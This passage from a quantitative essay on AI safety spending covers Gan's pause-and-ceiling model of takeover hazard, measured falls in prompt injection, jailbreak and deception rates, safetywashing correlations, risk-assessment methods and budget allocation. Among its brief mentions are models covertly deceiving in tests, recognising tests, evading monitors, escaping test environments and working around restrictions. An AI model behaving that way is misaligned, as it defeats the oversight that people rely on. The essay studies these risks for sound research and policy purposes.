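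This plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. That threshold is above the 0.57 minimum mainly because the final step upward is itself dangerous. At full pace, step hazard equals state hazard, which doubles the total hazard and requires one more halving. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, he can neither offer a plan nor rule one out.

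At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. But customers would receive nothing for 30 months, so they would lose all of the first two years' services and 13% of the value of services over five years. The five-year loss looks small because compute and quality grow so fast that five years of full-speed services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years alone.

Customers lose less if the laboratory keeps serving them during the replay:

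| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it works (fitted value = 1) | Two-year services lost | Five-year services lost | Risk at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide spare compute between safety and customers | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to 5% on safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |

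These figures make it possible to calculate a safety tax. Going from full speed to the 7.5-month plan halves the cumulative hazard about four times, and each halving gives up about 1% of five-year services. Going from there to the 2% plan halves the hazard twice more, and each halving gives up over 4%. Neither calculation puts a value on the delay. The table also shows the value of better knowledge of productivity. A regulator who could rule out anything below the fitted value could choose the plan that loses 4.1% of services, while one who could rule out only values below 0.69 would need the plan that loses 13%.

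Most of the benefit comes from learning early, not from the ceiling. A laboratory that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would accumulate a 77% risk. Gan also simulated a laboratory that slows down only when it must to obey the ceiling, and uses the freed compute for safety. Its total risk is 64.5%, only about 10 points below the risk at full speed. If he halves the productivity and rescales the danger so that full speed still carries a 75% risk, obeying the ceiling raises the total to about 82%, because the laboratory spends many more months with dangerous models.

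When a laboratory pauses matters for the same reason. If compute stays constant, a one-month pause at the beginning removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard of 1.386. The reduction shrinks as models become more dangerous and less of the path remains to protect. After month 15.9, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, so the slope of this risk-reduction curve can become negative when it is measured against months of delay.

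### How much depends on the 40%

The fitted yield is the AI Futures Project's judgment expressed in different units. Gan acknowledges that "nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard". Chen and colleagues could count the chip-hours needed to halve a small model's deception score, but nobody knows how much a given improvement in that score reduces the chance of a takeover.

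The table shows how the result changes when we replace the 40% with other values and solve the same equation again. The full-speed risk stays at 75% and the ceiling at 1.6% per company. The last column gives the minimum time for the final model to meet the ceiling if all compute goes to safety. The regulator allows 30 months.

| Risk with assessors and caps | Yield per month | Halving time, usual safety share | Halving time, all compute | Minimum time |
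|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.117 | 5.9 months | 2.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 40% | 0.086 | 8.0 months | 2.9 months | 17.2 months |
| 50% | 0.060 | 11.5 months | 4.2 months | 21.7 months |
| 60% | 0.037 | 18.9 months | 6.9 months | 31.5 months |
| 70% | 0.014 | 51 months | 19 months | 74 months |

If the assessors cut the risk only to 60%, a halving takes about 19 months at the usual safety share instead of 8. The minimum time rises to 31.5 months, so no rule can keep both promises. The limit is at about 59%. A forecaster could easily move from 40% to 60% after an afternoon's discussion, and 60% is also what the proposed 1% average would add up to over 30 months. (The table lets the danger of unprotected models fall along with the yield, to keep full-speed risk at 75%. If that danger stayed at Gan's baseline, the 60% row would need about 40 months.)

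The result also depends on treating the assessors' regime as a pause. The AI Futures Project expects assessors to encourage safer designs, closer monitoring and the withdrawal of models that misbehave, none of which requires a year of waiting. If these measures account for some of the reduction in risk, safety research accounts for less of it, and the true yield is lower than 0.086.

Gan assumes that the laboratory keeps only 5% of its compute on safety during a pause. If it also moved its idle research compute into safety, it would learn 2.16 times as fast. The same fall from 75% to 40% would then imply a yield of only 0.040 at the usual share, or a halving every 17 months.

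One inconsistency points the other way. The 40% was a judgment about a system that caps risk, but Gan gets 64.5% when he simulates a cap directly with the fitted yield and the same year of delay. Getting 40% from the simulated cap would take a higher yield. Raising the yield by half, and adjusting the cap so that it again uses a year of delay, lowers the risk to about 15%, so the yield that gives 40% is presumably between the fitted value and 1.5 times that value.

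A wrong guess about the length of the full-speed period matters less. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the fitted yield barely changes, at 0.084, and the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50. But under learn-then-replay, putting all spare compute into safety then reduces five-year services by 43% instead of 13%, because customers wait 48 months before receiving any.

### Lower estimates of the starting risk

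Many people would reject the 75% figure. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the 75% figure, which assumes that AI companies race at full speed throughout the period. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also gave 75%, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort.

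Gan reran the model with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The minimum productivity stayed at 0.57 and the requirement for learn-then-replay stayed at 0.69. These results are weak evidence of robustness because they follow from how he set up the test. He assumed that the pause would cut the hazard in the same proportion as before, and he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the starting risk. A final model that is a fifth as dangerous must then meet a ceiling a fifth as high, so the required cut is still 57-fold.

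A regulator might prefer to keep the ceiling fixed, since the starting risk doesn't change whether 1.6% a month is acceptable. The last column below shows the minimum time under a fixed ceiling, a case Gan doesn't study.

| Full-speed risk | Gan's adjusted ceiling, per company per month | Minimum time with the adjusted ceiling | Minimum time with a fixed 1.6% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6% | 17.2 months | 17.2 months |
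| 25% | 0.34% | 17.2 months | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 0.12% | 17.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 5% | 0.06% | 17.2 months | 3.2 months |

With the fixed ceiling, someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks the laboratory needs 11 fewer months of all-out safety research than someone who puts it at 75%. The 40% and 60% rows of the earlier table differ by more, about 14 months. A dispute about how well safety research works can therefore matter more than a dispute about whether AI is likely to take over.

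### Competitors' responses

In his paper on racing, Gan replaces the single laboratory that follows a regulator's rule with three that choose their own pace. They offset some of the benefit of safer technology by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and the pace stayed the same, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories would raise the share of compute they use for capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. If one rule set the pace for all three to maximise their joint profits, the risk would be about 6% even without the more productive safety research.

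This paper uses the same fitted yield and so has the same weakness. If the assessors' regime left a risk above about 49%, the laboratories in the model would not choose the 50% research share that Gan takes as his starting point, however strong the competition was.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises global risk when a second country keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up at a dangerous stage.

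### No floor, and knowledge that never expires

The factor e^(−S) can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero, so Gan's model rules out a minimum hazard above zero by assumption. Someone who thinks loss of control is an inherent risk would dispute this assumption, and the fit to the 75% and 40% figures can't settle the disagreement.

Even a very low floor on hazard would change the conclusion. Suppose safety research could never remove the last 2% of a model's unprotected hazard. With the same yield and a full-speed risk of 75%, adding this floor to the risk model raises the risk after the year's pause from 40% to about 44%, a difference too small for any forecaster to detect. But the final model's hazard would stay above the ceiling of 0.0492 a month no matter how long safety work continued, so the regulator would have to relax the ceiling or stop development before the final milestone.

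The model also assumes that lessons from an early system protect people equally well against much stronger ones. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on somewhat larger models, but this is only mildly encouraging because those models were still small. Gan tests a version in which half of the knowledge becomes useless over the period. In that version, learn-then-replay with all spare compute devoted to safety needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69, so it would fail even if the AI Futures Project's 40% were exactly right.

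It might then be better to delay the extra research until models are more advanced. If half the early knowledge fades and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, Gan finds that the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Starting then lowers the total risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. But neither pause would keep the monthly hazard below his ceiling.

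## Whether such curves can be estimated and extended to future systems

Gan's curve for loss of control plots the right quantity, the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody has measured any points on it. Researchers have taken many measurements of image classifiers, but the failure they measured does little harm in itself.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | What falls | What people spend | Size of the fall | Evidence of a floor | Adaptive attackers | Distance from actual harm |
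|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Yearly risk of death | Pounds | Varies by workplace | Not needed for the decision | Not relevant | None |
| Image classifiers | Attacked pictures mislabelled | Training compute | 100% → 25% | 10–16%, or none, depending on the formula | Partly (a standard set of attack programs) | Large |
| Misuse safeguards | Attacks that succeed | Running compute, refused requests | 86% → 4.4% | None measured | In the timed tests, but not for this figure | Depends on how many attackers persist |
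| Prompt injection | Attacks that hijack an agent | Unfinished tasks | 36.1% → 0.5% | Argued for models, avoidable for systems | Not for this figure | Depends on the agent's permissions |
| Hallucination | Wrong answers | Right answers lost | 75% → 26% | Proved under special assumptions | Not relevant | Small if people act on the answers |
| Deceptive behaviour | Covert actions in tests | Unpublished for this figure | 13% → 0.4% | None estimated | No, and the model may recognise the test | Large |
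| Loss of control | Chance of a takeover | Compute and delay | 75% → 40%, by judgment | Assumed to be zero | Nobody can test it | None, but nobody has measured it |

Measuring the falls in halvings puts the AI figures on a common vertical scale. Loss of control fell by about one halving, deception by five, and prompt injection by about six. But the unit of spending differs from row to row, so the table can't show which risk is cheapest to reduce.

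When researchers pushed one approach further, the next reduction in failure rate usually required a larger sacrifice, in compute for image classifiers and in unfinished tasks for CaMeL. Anthropic avoided this with its misuse classifiers by changing the design, which lowered both the running cost and the vulnerability rate. No row in the table has a measured minimum failure rate.

The rows differ most in whether anything adapts to the defence. Old accident figures for a mine roof remain a fair guide while the mine stays the same, because the roof doesn't adapt to its supports. A figure for jailbreaks can go out of date as soon as somebody publishes a new technique.

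### Missing records of effort

Developers publish failure rates far more often than they publish what they spent to lower them, so anyone drawing a curve is tempted to plot failure rates against release dates rather than against spending.

Dates are a poor substitute, because more spending, better ideas, more capable models and more practised attackers all come at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute found that the expert time needed to break a leading system rose 40-fold in six months. Had that rate continued for another year, breaking one would have taken over 11,000 hours. In 2026 the institute's experts broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, although they were seeking help with cyberattacks, whereas the earlier tests concerned biology.

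However, rough records of effort would be good enough. If a developer misjudges its spending by a factor of two, its estimate of the halving cost is wrong by the same factor, but the halving costs of deception and sycophancy seem to differ by more than that in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists resources that affect safety, including a safety team's headcount, computing power and data-collection budget, all of which companies presumably track already.

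### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer could record its spending accurately and still overestimate the effect of that spending, because newer models are usually more capable, and capability alone can raise some safety scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

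The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured 71% of the variation in the test results. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark, with higher benchmark scores always meaning safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near that level adds little information.

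| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
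| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely track capability. More capable models are better at avoiding misconceptions, so part of any fall in hallucination may come from greater capability alone. More capable models did worse on jailbreaks and sycophancy, so if a developer lowers those failure rates in a stronger model, the improvement is probably due to work on those problems. Similarly, among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, those with higher accuracy on ordinary pictures tended to be less robust to an attack at the 8/255 limit (correlation −0.42).

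Two scores for the same property can give very different results. For the accuracy of a model's confidence, the correlation was 0.20 with calibration error but about 0.96 with the Brier score. The Brier score includes an extra term, p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both have perfectly accurate confidence, but the second gets a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.05 compared with 0.24, only because it is right more often.

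These correlations don't establish causes. A rich company might train larger models and also spend more on safety, and the effects of both would then be attributed to capability. Users benefit from fewer errors whatever the cause. A high correlation casts doubt on how much of the fall in risk came from safety work, but it doesn't change the measured level of risk.

Later evidence is less consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the sample to about 40 models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in their first seven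 models (−0.64) also disappeared with 18 (0.02). A quarter of random groups of seven models showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so small samples are unreliable here.

Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that developers' effort matters.

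*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and reports that those sharing a label of refusal, bias or safety detection often rank the same models quite differently. A model can also improve on one kind of safety test and get worse on another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark but did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview on alignment.

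Hendrycks and Mazeika had already proposed in 2022 that researchers address this by measuring how much a method improves both safety and general capability, and showing that the balance has shifted towards safety. Suppose that among ordinary models, every 10-point gain in capability goes with 8 fewer failures per 100 tests. If a new model is 10 points more capable and has 12 fewer failures per 100 tests, the extra four can be attributed to its safety work. This estimate is approximate because the ordinary models had some safety work too.

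Testing the same model with and without a safeguard gives a cleaner comparison. The figures in the first table for misuse safeguards, prompt injection and deception all come from such tests. Ren and colleagues doubt that norms of this kind last once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easy way to raise the score.

### Fewer failures and more harm

Suppose a developer releases a model that fails a tenth as often as the old one, and people then use it more and trust it with more important work:

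- Old model: 0.1% of tasks fail × 1 million tasks × £100 of harm per failure = £100,000 a year
- New model: 0.01% of tasks fail × 20 million tasks × £1,000 of harm per failure = £2 million a year

The failure rate falls tenfold, but total harm rises twentyfold.

Anthropic described a similar situation with Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company considered it both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because people will follow a good guide up harder mountains. In its own risk report, Anthropic noted that the model was better at working around restrictions and that people used it more autonomously.

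More capable models can also cause new kinds of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. The failure rate may rise too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

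Wider use alone raises the total risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the chance that one interaction causes harm from the chance that at least one does so in a year. If the chance per interaction is one in a billion, the yearly chance is about 10% with 100 million interactions a year and about 95% with 3 billion.

A developer can still estimate a curve, but must estimate use and severity separately and multiply them by the failure rate. In the two-line example, use and severity together grew 200-fold, so the failure rate had to halve about 7.6 times to keep total harm constant, but it halved only 3.3 times. Gan's model allows for this problem by making the hazard rise with capability, although its safety yield is fitted to a judgment.

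### A catastrophe that can happen only once

The multiplication requires a failure rate, and an unrepeatable catastrophe doesn't provide one. Ten years without a catastrophe are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 26%. Showing from the record alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the deeper difficulty that nobody can imagine all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them.

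Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks "cannot be tolerated even once", so developers should never treat any level of reliability as good enough. They recommend counting "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% has three. Each extra nine makes a catastrophe ten times less likely and lets civilisation last ten times as long on average, so they conclude that the returns don't diminish steeply.

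The value of each further reduction in risk depends on the period people care about. Over a century, cutting a yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total risk by about 54 percentage points, while the next tenfold cut lowers it by fewer than nine. With no time limit, the first cut adds 900 expected years of survival and the second adds 9,000.

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of accidents they had hardly ever seen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events that engineers could observe, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. AI developers could likewise count how often a model escapes its test environment or evades a monitor. But this method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, and Jackson and colleagues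 doubt that anyone can do so for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

### Problems that partial effort may not touch

Drawing a smooth curve means assuming that a little effort brings a little safety. Some risks may instead have a threshold, so that nothing improves until the whole problem is solved. Ren and colleagues summarise such an argument in a list of arguments they consider dubious. The argument is that an AI smarter than us could always find loopholes in our requests, so trying to plug them all is as hopeless as trying to patch every hole in the tax code. If one loophole is as bad as a hundred, the risk does not fall until the last one is closed.

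Fixing some of the vulnerabilities does help against an attacker with limited time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible techniques work, and an attacker tries them in random order, one a minute. The attacker succeeds after about an hour and a half on average. If the developer fixes nine of the ten, the average rises to more than eight hours, and many attackers would give up. But an AI that could try all 1,000 in a second would succeed within a second in either case. The objection is therefore most serious for the very capable systems that people worry about most, and tests with human attackers can't answer it.

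People can also plan for a threshold without knowing where it is. If forecasters think a solution will take anywhere from zero to 100 researcher-years, with each figure equally likely, every researcher-year adds one percentage point to the chance that the problem has been solved. The expected risk then falls steadily, although the actual risk will fall all at once. But this slope comes entirely from the forecast. Fifty researcher-years of flat test results would look the same whether the solution was a year away or didn't exist.

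### From test scores to expected losses

The reactor study used a method called probabilistic risk assessment. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and states. They object that AI companies usually add safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, without measuring the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

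They modelled nine scenarios, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. In each one,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each necessary step, such as gaining access and then running malicious code. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

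Expert judgment also links test scores to risk. The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI. They then showed experts a task from a cybersecurity benchmark, asked them to imagine a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and had them re-estimate the factors for attackers with that model. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges by computer and multiplied them to get a range of possible yearly losses. Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

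In seven of the scenarios, the best models of late 2025 raised the expected loss. Small effects can produce a large increase because the formula multiplies its factors. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs £200,000, the yearly loss is £10 million. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the loss becomes about £51 million.

Errors also multiply. If each of the four factors could be off by a multiple of two, the total could be off by a multiple of 16, or typically about four if the errors are independent. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage as the benchmark tasks became harder, which makes the effects of future models harder to forecast. Murray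 and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Some of these errors don't affect a risk-reduction curve, because a safeguard that halves the chance that one necessary step succeeds also halves the expected loss, however many attackers there are. This stops being true if attackers respond by trying more often or finding another route.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of harms but gives coarser estimates. Assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society and record their assumptions. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. This is sensible when data are scarce, but a developer could halve a risk three times, an eightfold reduction, without moving it out of a band that covers a factor of ten.

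Regulators don't yet have an agreed method. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### The data a curve needs

Suppose a developer tests a model before any safety spending, after $10 million and after $20 million, and finds failure rates of 20%, 11% and 6.5%. The simple curve from the first section fits these exactly, with a floor of 2% and a halving cost of $10 million. With about 2,400 tests, however, the last reading could easily be wrong by half a percentage point:

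| Last reading | Fitted floor | Halving cost | Predicted rate at $30 million | Predicted rate at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | None | $11.8 million | 3.2% | About 0% |
| 6.5% | 2.0% | $10.0 million | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 7.0% | 3.8% | $8.5 million | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The halving cost changes by less than a fifth either way, and the prediction for the next $10 million is good enough to plan with. But the floor, the only part of the curve that matters to the inherent-versus-operational distinction, could be anywhere from zero to nearly 4%.

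Even a fit like this one would require the developer to record the staff hours, computing time and lost capability for each safeguard, including failed attempts. Without the failed attempts, the curve would leave out the effort spent finding the method.

Testers need to fix the attackers' time, tools and definition of success while letting them adapt their attacks using any technique. Attackers will still become more skilled, so testers should also attack an older model again each time they test a new one. If last year's model took six hours to break then and takes three now, a new model that takes six hours is twice as hard to break as the old one, even though both took six hours when first tested. Tests for deception must also be ones the model doesn't recognise as tests.

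To extend the curve to future systems, developers would need the same measurements for several generations of models. Comparing two generations can show whether the halving cost has changed, and adding a third can show whether the change is continuing. Testing three generations at four levels of spending each would take only 12 rounds. The results would give developers some basis for forecasting the fourth generation, unless its design was very different.

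The last requirement is a stated link between failures in the test and real-world harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines one for jailbreaks. The developer measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long, and calculates the expected harm with and without the safeguards. The result would be uncertain, but if the developer publishes its estimate of novices' willingness, a critic can substitute a different one and recalculate the risk.

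## What the curves imply for deciding where to spend

Someone with a limited budget and several risks to reduce should put each unit of spending where it removes the most expected harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Each risk's curve usually flattens as spending on it grows, so the best use of the next million dollars changes. Once two risks offer the same reduction for the next million, the spender should divide the money so that the slopes of their curves stay equal. If one slope were steeper, moving a million dollars to that risk from the other would reduce the total harm.

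### Dividing a budget between A and B

Risks A and B, the invented examples from the first section, both start at 20%. A has a floor of 2%, and every $10 million spent on it halves the part above that floor. B has no floor, and every $100 million spent on it halves the whole risk. For now, suppose both would do the same damage.

At the start, a million dollars reduces A nine times as much as it reduces B. A's slope halves with every $10 million spent on it, so the two slopes become equal after log₂ 9, or about 3.17, halvings. The first $31.7 million should therefore go to A. After that, keeping the slopes equal means spending ten dollars on B for every dollar on A, or about 91% of the rest on B, because B's slope takes ten times as much money to halve.

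| Division of $100 million | Risk A | Risk B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to B, the "operational" risk | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| All to A | 2.0% | 20% | 22.0% |
| Half each | 2.6% | 14.1% | 16.7% |
| Equal slopes ($37.9 million to A) | 3.3% | 13.0% | 16.3% |

The marginal rule does much better than following the label, but only slightly better than an even split. It also tolerates errors in cost estimates. For example, a spender who wrongly believed that halving A's gap cost $20 million would spend $52.8 million on A and end up with a total of 16.9%.

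### Different stakes and shared causes

If A and B would cause different amounts of damage, the spender should multiply each one's slope by its damage. If B were 100 times as harmful as A, the first $347 million should go to B, even though A is still much cheaper to reduce. If A were ten times as harmful as B, A would get the first $65 million instead of the first $31.7 million. The increase is only about $33 million because A's slope falls so quickly.

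A shared cause can change the answer more. Suppose both dangers often begin with poor computer security, and every $50 million spent on security halves B and the part of A above its floor. Security is only a fifth as good at reducing A as A's own programme, but it also reduces B. The best plan is then to spend $18.5 million on A's programme and everything else on security, and B's own programme never gets any money. With $100 million, the total falls to about 10.1% instead of 16.3%.

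Shared attackers have the opposite effect. If every two attacks prevented through A lead to one more through B, half the benefit of spending on A disappears.

### When nobody knows the curve

For many AI risks, nobody has the measurements to calculate a slope. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written by Owen Cotton-Barratt for the Global Priorities Project, proposes a starting assumption for such cases. It considers problems that people need to solve only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Each problem has a difficulty, D, the amount of resources needed to solve it, and spending less than D achieves nothing.

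His main assumption is about how uncertain people are. If they don't know even the order of magnitude of D, they shouldn't think it very likely (more than 30%, say) that D lies in any particular tenfold range. He approximates this by spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so D is as likely to be between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

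chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success, which is what he means by logarithmic returns. The derivative gives the chance that the next unit of spending solves the problem:

chance from the next unit = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

This chance is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If people have spent z without success, they know that D is greater than z, so y/z replaces y/x in the second formula.

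If D is somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion, each doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, as estimated before any money is spent. After $10 million without success, the next million has about a 1.4% chance of solving the problem. After $1 billion without success, the next million has about a 0.04% chance, roughly a thirtieth as much.

This is the basis of the case for working on neglected problems. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of another dollar as k × B / z, where k measures how tractable the problem is, B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, and z is what people have already spent. In the simplest case, k is p / ln(y/z), where p is the chance of eventually finding a solution and y is what the hardest plausible case would take. The logarithm makes k fairly insensitive to errors about the difficulty. If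 y is 10,000 times z instead of 100 times, k falls only by half. But with k and B fixed, a hundredfold difference in past spending changes the value of another dollar a hundredfold.

He uses a version of this formula to estimate the value of fusion research. If the world spends $5 billion a year on it, a solution is worth $1 trillion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's, each extra dollar produces roughly $22 of benefit.

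The formula and the marginal rule together give a simple way to divide money between problems nobody understands well. The slopes are equal when total spending on each problem is proportional to k × B. A problem ten times as important should get about ten times as much in total, including what others have already spent, unless there is good reason to think it much more or less tractable.

The model can also represent the claim that a risk is inherent. If a solution may not exist, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the value of the work by the chance that one does. Someone who is 75% sure that nobody can remove a risk should value work on removing it at a quarter of what it would be worth if a solution certainly existed. The work may still be the best use of the money if the harm is large and few people are working on the risk.

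### An application to AI timelines

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the model to AI safety. He compared work to prepare for roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work to prepare for it arriving 20 to 70 years from now. The later scenario seemed more likely, but more people would have time to work on it, so an extra unit of work would add less.

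He collected estimates from researchers at his institute and used the medians. Early arrival was judged 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and total resources ten times as large for the late scenario. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the late one. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, work on the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

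The first result is very sensitive to the estimates used. The ratio is 0.12 with the lowest estimate for each factor and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be investing too little in the early scenario.

### When returns are not logarithmic

We assume logarithmic returns when we don't know how hard a problem is, so knowing more about the problem can justify a different curve. If a solution must include a predictable task costing $1 billion, spending $10 million won't complete it. If a slow method would certainly work for $1 billion, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that amount. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that doubling spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have made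 no appreciable difference, because neither sum could pay for distributing it to billions of people.

The post argues that, with logarithmic returns, most problems people seriously consider differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. It lists exceptions, including impossible problems, problems nobody has a plan for attacking, and problems whose cost rises in proportion to the work, such as hauling away a pile of rubbish. Another commenter points out that neglect can be a warning, since a field may have little money because nobody knows what to do with it or because there are no organisations to spend it.

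Whole research fields may also have logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt shows why this could happen if a field's problems range widely in difficulty and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable. Researchers solve the easy ones first, and each doubling of resources then yields roughly the same benefit. As evidence, he notes that the United States has approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially, though he acknowledges there may be other explanations.

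He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones, measured by the number of leading contributors. AI safety is a young field, so this difference could matter. If one field has a hundredth of another's resources, the next dollar achieves 100 times as much there under logarithmic returns, but only ten times as much under square-root returns.

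### How much to spend in total

So far, the budget has been fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the marginal rule to choose the budget's size, asking how much consumption people should give up to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone.

His curve has the same form as the simple one in the first section. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes once, at the end of ten years. Half of that risk can never be removed, and spending an entire year's GDP would halve the rest. If e is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

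risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−e)

Jones values a life at about $10 million, a standard figure in US policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). People should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the reduction in risk it could buy. In the baseline, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

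| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
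| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. When spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of half, people should spend less than in the baseline, because they reach a low level of risk sooner.

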